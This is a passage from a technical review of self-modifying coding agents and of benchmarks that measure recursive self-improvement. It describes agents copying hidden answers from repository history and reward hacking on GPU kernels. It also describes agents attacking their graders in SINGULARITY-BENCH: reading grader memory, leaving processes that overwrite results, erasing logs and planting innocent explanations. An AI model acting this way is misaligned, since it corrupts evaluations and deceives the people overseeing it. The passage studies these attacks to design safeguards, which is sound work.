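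In SWE-CI, most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so on more than half. These breakages became more frequent in later rounds for 12 models and smaller for 11. Both are weak majorities, so the results don't show a general rule about how breakages change over time.

It gives clearer evidence about style. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions such as line length better than the human developers did, but all 20 wrote code that scored worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers did. Agents in SlopCodeBench wrote verbose code, but they started from nothing, whereas these models could solve the tasks with small additions to code that people had already organised.

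In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which Orlanski and colleagues cite as EvoClaw, pass rates fell from 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when agents had to continue from their own earlier code. All of these results come from models released by early 2026 or shortly afterwards, and newer models may do better.

### A program with only itself as author

None of these experiments had an agent extend its own scaffold for many generations, so we can only infer that the same problems would appear there. The conditions are similar, since each version inherits the code of the one before and the reasons behind earlier decisions may be lost.

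Security flaws would be the harder problem because they usually don't affect a coding score. If each edit had a 1 in 50 chance of adding a flaw that the benchmark couldn't detect, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such flaw after 50 independent edits, and every later version would inherit it. The log example could matter directly for an agent that reads its own logs to decide what to improve, because it might find an entry planted through a web page or a downloaded file.

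Poor structure would eventually lower the score by making later edits fail, but by then the agent might have built many versions on the same code. A benchmark that tests each version once, soon after the edit, would favour quick additions over a reorganisation that helps several generations later.

Developers could limit the damage by keeping the scaffold small, since mini-SWE-agent has only 100 lines, and by saving old versions so they can return to a cleaner one. They could also add security tests and a measure of erosion to the rule that decides which changes to keep. PRECEPT shows that such a rule can work for short functions. However, a scaffold's security depends largely on its own rules about which commands the agent may run and which files it may change. PRECEPT's principles failed to supply this kind of project-specific knowledge in real repositories.

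## Benchmarks as the selection rule in agents that rewrite themselves

Every self-modifying agent needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Most current systems use the score on a selection benchmark, a set of tasks whose results determine which versions the system develops further. Errors in the score therefore affect later versions of the agent.

### From a proof to a score

The Gödel machine has a much stricter rule. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with two parts. One acts in the world and collects reward. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's own code. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected total future reward than keeping the present code. Once it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite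 anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present code, it may still find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that the machine would not do better by waiting, which prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time and memory.

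Such proofs are impractical for coding agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with an experiment that builds the new version and counts the benchmark tasks it solves. This count measures what the new version can do now, but not what later versions built on it might achieve.

### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which has a Linux shell and an editor that can only show or replace whole files. The model's weights stay fixed, so only the scaffold changes. The system keeps an archive of versions and runs for 80 iterations, each producing one new version.

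An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. A version with score α and n working children has the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours versions that have had few children. For example, a version that scores 50% and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050. A version that scores only 20% but has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost as likely to become a parent.

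Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures using the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the issue, the submitted patch, the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one improvement to the agent, written as a GitHub issue. Its instructions require an improvement that would help on any repository. This is an important safeguard because o1 has seen the hidden tests and could otherwise pass on hints about particular tasks.

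The parent resolves this issue as it would any other, except that the repository contains its own code. The edited copy is the child.

The system tests the child in stages to save money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The child first attempts ten tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. The tasks cover a narrow range of projects, as the first 60 all come from Django and Sphinx, and 153 of the 200 come from Django.

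Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards all other children. The agent cannot change the diagnosis step or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

### What 80 iterations produced

The best version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores come from older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and $22,000 to reach a similar score.

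Some of its edits reproduced features that SWE-agent's designers had already found useful, such as viewing part of a file and replacing a few lines instead of the whole file. Another edit makes the agent reset the repository and try again, up to three attempts in total, if the finished patch is empty or changes only test files. The system also changed the agent to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each task.

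Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones. In one, the original agent made all the edits, even after it had produced better versions. Its scores rose at first, then levelled off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so a bad edit made later improvements harder. The simpler systems scored lower than the full system on both benchmarks.

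The comparison with the fixed editor gives some evidence that a better coding agent is also better at editing itself. The other comparison shows why the archive keeps weak versions. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

### A single lineage and an editable improver

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents a similar system, usually called SICA, in which a single agent both solves tasks and edits its own code. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes two differences from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each generation of SICA builds on the best-scoring version so far, so there is a single lineage. Three language-model reviewers with different instructions also examine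 each proposed change before the agent makes it.

The reviewers can object to a change for reasons that no test covers. But because the system always builds on the top scorer, a version that scores well by luck becomes the starting point for all later versions until one beats its score.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agent edit the process that improves it. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that modifies the whole program, including itself. The meta agent can therefore rewrite how it analyses failures and plans changes, steps that people had set and the agent could not change in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main experiments, people still controlled the choice of parents and the scoring, so the agent could not change the selection rule.

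With this extra freedom, the median Polyglot score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 selection tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set. The freedom made little difference for coding, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had made similar gains with a diagnosis step that people had written specifically for coding.

Hyperagents had a clearer advantage on other work. Their median test accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted was 71%, compared with zero for the original Darwin Gödel Machine and 59% for a version people had adapted to the task. The 12-point lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant. The starting agent had also scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format.

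### Answers left in the repository

The Polyglot results have another weakness. While testing Hyperagents on Polyglot-style tasks, Roesner and Kohno noticed that the agent could reach the hidden tests and the reference solution. The system reset each repository to its starting point but left a later commit containing both in the history. In some preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that commit and copied from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code had the same fault. The Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and agreed that removing the history would fix it.

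Nobody has shown that this leak affected the published scores. The original Polyglot experiments used older models, which may never have looked for the answers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues later built the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code, so their Polyglot experiments may have had the same leak.

A leak of this kind would also favour versions that search the history more often.

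### Whether a better coder is a better self-modifier

Zhang, Hu and colleagues state their key assumption that a higher coding score indicates a better ability to self-modify. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each version of an agent in completed runs, they compared the score used to choose parents with the best score its descendants reached. With the scores used by SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Some mediocre versions had stronger descendants than some high-scoring versions did.

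Noise explains part of this mismatch. A score from 60 tasks has a standard error of up to 6.5 points. If the versions' true success rates varied by about the same amount, noise in the score would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.7. The best descendant's score is also noisy, and a version with many descendants has more chances that one of them gets a high score by luck. The results show that the measured score is a poor guide to an agent's potential, but because of this noise they don't show how closely coding ability and self-modification ability are related.

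The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a different guide. It takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, a group that consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. The system estimates a version's potential as

tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade.

Suppose version A solves 36 of 60 tasks, and its two children solve 30 and 27. Version B solves 30, and its two children solve 33 and 36. A scores higher than B, 60% against 50%. But A's clade, which here means A and its children, has solved 93 of 180 tasks (51.7%), while B's has solved 99 (55.0%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually build on B.

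For each version, it draws a random value from the range of success rates that fits the clade's results, then builds on the version with the highest draw. This means it does not always choose the highest estimate, and clades with few results can still be chosen because their range is wide. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with this measure, leaving out the results most closely tied to the best descendant, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.87.

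A Gödel machine takes later rewrites into account, but this was lost when a score replaced the proof. The measure restores it by using the scores of descendants as evidence about where such rewrites lead. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true potential of each clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under simplifying assumptions such as that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system can only estimate that potential, so the theorem does not guarantee its results.

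The Huxley-Gödel Machine can also test any version on one task at a time, so it doesn't have to run another 51 tests on a version that fails nine tasks in a row. It creates a new version whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing versions. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 versions, with fewer than 15 tests each on average. Testing every version on 60 tasks would allow only 13.

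Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same models and a budget of 800 tests.

| System | Best agent on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Processor hours | Best agent on Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Run failed | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

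On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, a difference too small to show which search is better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lower use of processor time is more convincing evidence, though some of the reduction comes from running tests and edits in parallel. SICA's run broke down after 360 tests because its input kept exceeding the model's limit.

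Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that one of them, by Liu and colleagues, reached 78.3% on the same 60 tasks. That system used a different model, so the score doesn't show that its selection rule is better.

The Hyperagents experiments tested skill at improving agents more directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave each meta agent, held fixed, 50 attempts to produce a better agent for grading solutions to mathematics problems, a task new to it. The original meta agent's median gain was zero. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also produced almost no gain, although they had improved a lot at their own tasks, judging papers and designing rewards for robots. Meta agents that Hyperagents had developed on those same tasks produced large gains. Skill at a task and skill at improving agents can therefore develop separately,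 at least outside coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that this does not show that the improvement speeds itself up.

### The best of 80 equal agents

Even if the score were a perfect guide on average, choosing the highest of many scores would exaggerate the progress. Suppose a system produces 80 versions that are all equally good. Each has an even chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks once. The standard error is 6.5 points, so about two thirds of the versions score between 43.5% and 56.5%. The highest of 80 such scores is, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate:

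50% + 2.4 × 6.5 ≈ 66%.

The score appears to have risen by 16 points, although no version is better than any other. This selection bias grows slowly as the search gets longer. With 800 equally good versions, the best would appear to score about 70%.

Real agents vary less from run to run than this, because some tasks are much easier for them than others. Suppose every version always solves 20 of the 60 tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 20. The true rate is still 50%, but the standard error falls to 3.7 points. The best of 80 versions would appear to score about 59%.

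Some edits also raise the winner's score by helping with the chosen 60 tasks but not with others, for example because they suit the way Django organises its tests. Running the winner again on the same tasks would remove the effect of luck but not of these edits. Testing it on fresh, held-out tasks removes both effects from the score. In the example with 80 equal versions, the winner's expected score on fresh tasks is 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points if there are 200 tasks.

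The Darwin Gödel Machine's third stage only partly corrects for luck in selection, because its 200 tasks include the 60 used to choose which agents reach it. If a lucky agent scored 66% on those 60 and 50% on the other 140, its combined score would be about 55%. Luck alone still cannot explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because if all 80 versions had a true rate of 20%, the best would score about 33% on 60 tasks.

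On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain was smaller on tasks that were not used for selection. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 selection tasks and 30.7% on all 225, which implies about 29% on the other 175. The original agent scored about 14% on both groups, so the gain was 24 points on the selection tasks and about 14 on the rest.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, so the agent can't study the test. But if the same hidden tasks determine which of 80 rewrites are kept, they have become a selection benchmark too, and the final score has to come from a fresh set of tasks.

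### What carries over to other models and tasks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether their agents' edits also help other models. On the 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best scaffold raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. They concluded that the improvements generalise across models.

The Polyglot results give much weaker support for this conclusion. The system developed its scaffold with o3-mini, whose score on the full set rose by 16.5 points. The same scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 1.3 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.2, or about three tasks each. Many of the system's edits probably compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

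These experiments changed the model but kept tasks that had influenced the search. Wang and colleagues also tried new tasks. They first ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with 8,000 tests, and the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the resulting agent on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so the gain fell from 8.2 points to 5.3. SWE-agent, which has a scaffold designed by people, solved one task fewer with the same model (39.6%), so the search matched it on unseen tasks without clearly beating it.

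### ELITE and improvement without task scores

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop needs task scores. Their system, ELITE, reads its own source code, proposes seven improvements and implements each one separately, starting from the same parent. Automatic checks then reject any child that does not compile, cannot load its tools or has changed files outside the permitted area.

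ELITE compares the code of the remaining children, selects the changes that should work together and writes them into a new copy of the parent, rather than choosing one child as the winner. If this copy passes further checks on how the agent calls its tools, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise ELITE keeps the old one.

In one generation, for example, the agent's shell tool didn't report whether a command had failed, and it timed out when a command printed 100,000 lines. One child fixed only the failure reporting, and another fixed only the handling of long output. The version that combined their changes fixed both problems. An overall score for each child would not have shown that the two changes complemented each other.

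Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the two Gödel machines, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. The Gödel machines used 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks as their selection benchmark. The scores are averages over three full runs of each system. The last two columns come from the Gödel machines' original runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Task tests during the search | Cost |
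|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

The two Gödel machines gained 27 and 28 points on the tasks that guided their search and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro and also improved on the other two. Its SWE-bench Pro score has no selection bias because those results never influenced its choices.

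Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the columns. ELITE also gained much more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere, although it never used the scores, so the starting scaffold probably had faults that mattered most on those tasks. The contrast was also weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, with which the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine each gained 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.7 for ELITE. That 2.7-point difference is little more than one task out of 50, and each Gödel machine had only one run.

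A variant of ELITE isolates the effect of choosing by score. It produced as many children as the normal version, but in each round it tested all seven on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the highest scorer. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 6.1 points above the normal version. But it scored 3.3 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 7.3 points lower on Polyglot, where it finished slightly below the starting agent. Selection bias and narrow adaptation would produce this pattern, though the variant was run only once.

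ELITE's success may depend on how easy the starting agent was to improve. When Ren, Rong and colleagues later tested the children from the first successful round of one run, six of the seven scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, compared with 60.0% for the parent. When almost any sensible edit helps, choosing among them matters less. Scores may become more useful once the obvious faults are gone, because it's then harder to tell from the code which edits will help.

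Some evidence suggests that ELITE can also improve a scaffold that people have already refined. Starting from mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3% and gained eight points on SWE-bench Verified and six on Polyglot. This was a single run, and the SWE-bench Pro gain was only seven tasks.

Because ELITE works without scores, it can't detect when an update lowers them. In the DeepSeek run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined most closely, two of the five accepted updates lowered the SWE-bench Pro score. The automatic checks catch only versions that don't work properly, but removing them brought the final agents' average scores below the starting agent's on all three benchmarks, to 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot.

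## Benchmarks that measure self-improvement itself

ELITE's developers tested intermediate versions of the agent as well as the final one, and discovered that two updates had made it worse. A benchmark of improvement has to test successive versions of an agent, rather than the single version that a benchmark of skill needs, and separate the effect of the changes from luck, extra spending and familiarity with the practice tasks.

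### What a test of improvement needs

In their survey, Ren and colleagues define the score of version t of an agent as

mₜ = the average of Φ(x, τ) over held-out tasks,

where x is a task, τ (tau) is the agent's trajectory on it and Φ (phi) is the grader. They recommend publishing this score for every version, because progress can stall or reverse. If five successive versions score 40%, 55%, 62%, 50% and 48%, the best score suggests a gain of 22 points, but the system finished only eight points above its starting level. An average can also hide losses, so they want researchers to report how often a new version fails tasks that an earlier one solved.

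Fair comparisons need limits on both the search for improvements and the resources each version may use per task. Without the second limit, an agent could raise its score just by making more attempts, which may explain part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. Ren and colleagues also ask for repeated runs, a breakdown of costs and a record of any human help. If a model judged the work during the search, they advise using a different judge for the final results, because the agent may have adapted to how the original judge scores work.

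Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" in *What Improves, Who Drives It* to mean the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. They point out that a system can keep producing better agents while its improver stays the same. A direct test of recursive improvement would give an old and a new improver the same agent and budget, then compare the agents they produce.

### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

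Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed the study in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* around four criteria. A run must produce several improvements, since one could be luck. Every version must get the same budget. The gains must appear on tasks not used in selection, and the comparison must include a strong agent built by people.

Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent. The agent receives a program and a metric, such as the accuracy of a model that the program trains, and repeatedly edits the program to improve the metric. AIDE² rewrites the agent's scaffold but not the weights of its underlying model. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but AIDE² grades the result on private data and keeps a rewritten scaffold only if its average private score beats the best so far.

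In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The researchers' company, Weco AI, had spent two years developing its production agent, which scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

AIDE² had chosen the winner by its private score, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks, covering programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four. The weather result is especially interesting because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

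The agent from step 47 did better than the final one, from step 85, on the machine learning competitions and the weather task, even though the later rewrites had improved the selection score.

Many of the useful changes were to the agent's memory. The original agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the final one used a short summary. This made its prompts about seven times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, so the same money could pay for more attempts.

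The final agent also added a patch to stop one task's scoring script from crashing on every test case whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it. But because of the patch, some of the rise in the private score may come from fewer crashes and not from better research.

The final agent also did less reward hacking. In this test, agents wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), and saw how fast each one ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the speed-up remained. Out of 38 cases, the original agent reward hacked in 21 (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%) and the production agent in 15 (39%). The final agent's lead over the production agent is only three cases. The measure may also count honest work tuned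 to the wrong conditions as reward hacking.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared improvers directly in what they call an ignition test. They used either the agent from step 47 or the production agent to improve the same starting agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The self-improved agent reached its final range sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but they consider the result inconclusive with so few runs. The study therefore gives good evidence that a system can improve a research agent repeatedly, but no evidence yet that the improved agent is better at making further improvements.

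### Five levels of generalisation in SelfImprove-Bench

AIDE²'s outside benchmarks show whether its gains carry over, but their tasks differ from the practice tasks in many ways at once. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the distance from the practice tasks in steps. It counts a gain as self-improvement to the extent that the gain persists on instances, difficulty levels and tasks that the agent never saw while it was changing. It calls a gain confined to the practice instances "task fitting".

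The tasks are six games, and for most of them a program can generate many new instances at a chosen difficulty. The agent plays a series of instances and may revise its scaffold after each new instance, while the model stays fixed. Xu and colleagues tested three methods on each game, for a total of 18 method-task pairs. ACE maintains a playbook of written advice, AHE revises prompts, tools and other scaffold code, and Hyperagents can edit the whole program, including the code that makes the improvements.

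| Level | What the agent plays in the test | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | An instance it has already played | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances of the same game at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | A different game that relies on the same main capability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that relies mainly on another capability | 5 of 8 (Hyperagents only) |

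The main capabilities are exploration, reasoning and planning. Most gains carried over to new and harder instances, but only half of the pairs improved on a different game that relies on the same capability. All three methods did better at the game Sweepmine after practising Hero, but worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine.

Replay scores fell in eight of the 18 pairs, which suggests that later revisions can damage earlier skills. However, the baseline at G0 differs from the one at levels G1 to G4, which compare the final agent with the original. G0 compares the agent at the replay with the agent just before it first played that instance. That earlier agent might already have been revised many times, so there may have been less improvement left to measure.

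To compare games with different scoring scales, Xu and colleagues use an index:

index = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before).

For example, AHE's score on new instances of Hero rose from 0.097 to 0.526. With a reference score of 1, the index is

(0.526 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.429 / 0.903 = 47.5%.

AHE's changes closed almost half of the gap between its original score and the reference.

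When that gap is small, a small change in score causes a large change in the index. In the game Farm, AHE's score on new instances fell only from 1.105 to 1.080, but its index was −33.8% because the agent had started just 0.074 below the reference. The index also depends on which reference is used. Judging by the published figures, the references for new instances of Farm and Combat are the final scores of Hyperagents itself, so its index of 100% in those games doesn't show that it reached an independent standard.

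A separate experiment shows an example of task fitting. Hyperagents practised Combat either on varied instances of medium difficulty or on the same instance throughout. With varied practice, its score on new medium instances rose from about 0.60 to 1.43. With a single instance, it rose only to 0.77, about a fifth of the gain from varied practice. A developer who tested only the practised instance could not have predicted this difference.

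The benchmark also records what the agents changed. Of the 915 changes that remained at the end, 88% affected prompts and memory, 12% affected the rest of the scaffold, and none affected the improver, although Hyperagents could have edited it. In another experiment, on Combat, Xu and colleagues had a variant of Hyperagents improve an existing scaffold and explicitly allowed it to edit the improver too. It scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed, which is modest evidence from one game that editing the improver can help.

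Xu and colleagues chose games because games have clear rules and adjustable difficulty. They present their benchmark as a complement to tests on real work. Its results don't show that the same methods would improve an agent's work in a large repository, where requirements are unclear and a bad edit can break something that no test covers.

### Building the parts of an AI system

*SINGULARITY-BENCH*, by Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), is closer to the work of making a new AI model. Each of its six tasks covers one stage of building and running a coding agent. The agent starts from a minimal codebase and has four to 12 hours to work without internet access. The researchers compare its work with a human-built solution on the same hardware.

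The evaluation covered 11 agents, each combining one of seven models with either Claude Code or Codex as the scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code performed best.

| Task | Human-built reference | Reference score | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 (lower is better) | 12.77 | 1.11 |
| Prepare a small model for later reinforcement learning | PRISM recipe | 0.175 | 0.319 | 1.82 |
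| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.99 |
| Run a large model for many requests | SGLang | $8.18 per GPU-hour | $11.52 per GPU-hour | 1.41 |
| Build a scaffold for a coding agent | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 |
| Manage 28 models on 16 GPUs | NVIDIA Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 |

The score for training from scratch is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. The dollar figures are simulated income from completed requests.

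The Singularity-Index is the average of the six ratios, with a failed task counted as zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 1.25, and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex came second with 0.97. The ten agents other than Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. Failed tasks account for some of the low scores. Six of the 11 agents scored zero on the task of running a large model.

Claude Opus 5.5's top index depends heavily on one task, preparing a small model, where its ratio was 1.82. It averaged 1.14 on the other five. Its lead on the scaffold task also depends on a single bug fix. That task combines GPU programming with six attempts at fixing bugs, and the scaffold that Claude Opus 5.5 built did worse than Claude Code on the GPU programming but fixed three bugs instead of two. With one fewer fix, its score would have been about 0.40, below the reference.

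Repeated runs would show how stable these results are, but they take a lot of compute. The evaluation used about 350 GPU-hours per agent. The tasks' time limits add up to 262 GPU-hours, so 350 is not enough for two full attempts at every task.

Scores also depended on the scaffold. GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.49 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex.

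### Added protection against cheating

An agent that builds a whole system can interfere with its own grading in many ways. Zhou and colleagues first tested Harbor, a framework that Terminal-Bench also uses. Harbor confines the agent to a restricted container and then checks its work in a container with full privileges. This setup is vulnerable because the grader has to run the agent's code.

The researchers had three models invent attacks and a fourth carry them out. In one successful attack, the agent hid a program inside the part of its submission that generates text. When the grader ran it, the program searched the grader's memory for the answers. In another, a hidden process kept running after the agent's session ended and overwrote the result file.

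Some agents still avoided detection after a model judge was added. Some erased the evidence from their own activity logs. Others left an innocent explanation for suspicious code, and the judge accepted it.

Zhou and colleagues then added five safeguards to Harbor and named the new version Breakwater:

- It checks whether the agent has altered any of the environment's programs.
- It controls which outside models the agent can call.
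- It stops every remaining process when the agent's session ends.
- It keeps a log that the agent can neither read nor change.
- It runs the submitted code in a separate restricted container before grading.

Breakwater caught all the attacks the paper lists, but the researchers designed it with those attacks in mind. BenchJack often found new exploits after its first round of repairs. The models that produced the attacks also scored far below Claude Opus 5.5 on the benchmark, so a stronger agent might find attacks they missed.

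### Whether matching the references implies recursive improvement

Zhou and colleagues infer that Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity". They use "singularity" to mean the point where an agent can recursively improve every phase of its own life cycle.

The results partly support this. The tasks cover a wide range of the engineering behind an AI agent, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on all of them. An agent that couldn't train or run a model would be unlikely to build its own successor.

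But the references are easier to beat than they may seem. They are public recipes and general-purpose programs, some of them adapted to the benchmark's hardware. No team of engineers competed under the same conditions. SGLang has to support many models and kinds of traffic, while the agent could design its program for one model and one workload. The models being tested had probably also seen much of the public code in training, so they may not have had to invent everything, even without internet access.

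The scale is also small. The best language models that agents trained from scratch had 1.15 to 1.44 billion parameters (the numbers that make up θ) and used four GPUs for 12 hours. When the task was to train a coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5 built one much weaker than itself. That agent solved 45% of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 scores 90.0% on the full set.

Most importantly, the benchmark stops after one round. Nobody combined the six parts into a new agent and had that agent build the next one. Recursive improvement requires each generation to be at least as good at this work as the one before, which the ignition test in AIDE² was meant to measure. The tasks also supply the goal and the metric, while people who develop new models have to decide what is worth trying.

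Narrower suites support weaker claims, but their results are easier to interpret because a change in the score points to a particular skill. In PostTrainBench, an agent improves an existing model by further training, with internet access and wide freedom over the method. RSI Bench combines several targeted tasks, including selecting data to train a model from scratch. Zhou and colleagues rate both as less complete than their own benchmark, using criteria they wrote for that benchmark.

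### Time horizons and the problem of measuring long tasks

Safety evaluators also use more general measures of AI's ability to do research and engineering, the best known of which is METR's time horizon. The tasks used to measure it cover skills needed for research or software engineering, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so a long horizon is indirect evidence about whether a model could help build its successor.

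As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. In a simple form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t))),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If b is 0.6, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long. A model with a 10-hour horizon would then be 80% reliable only on tasks of about two hours.

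The estimates become less precise when models can do nearly every task in the suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were guesses.

Measuring those times is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

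Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the trend.

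*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

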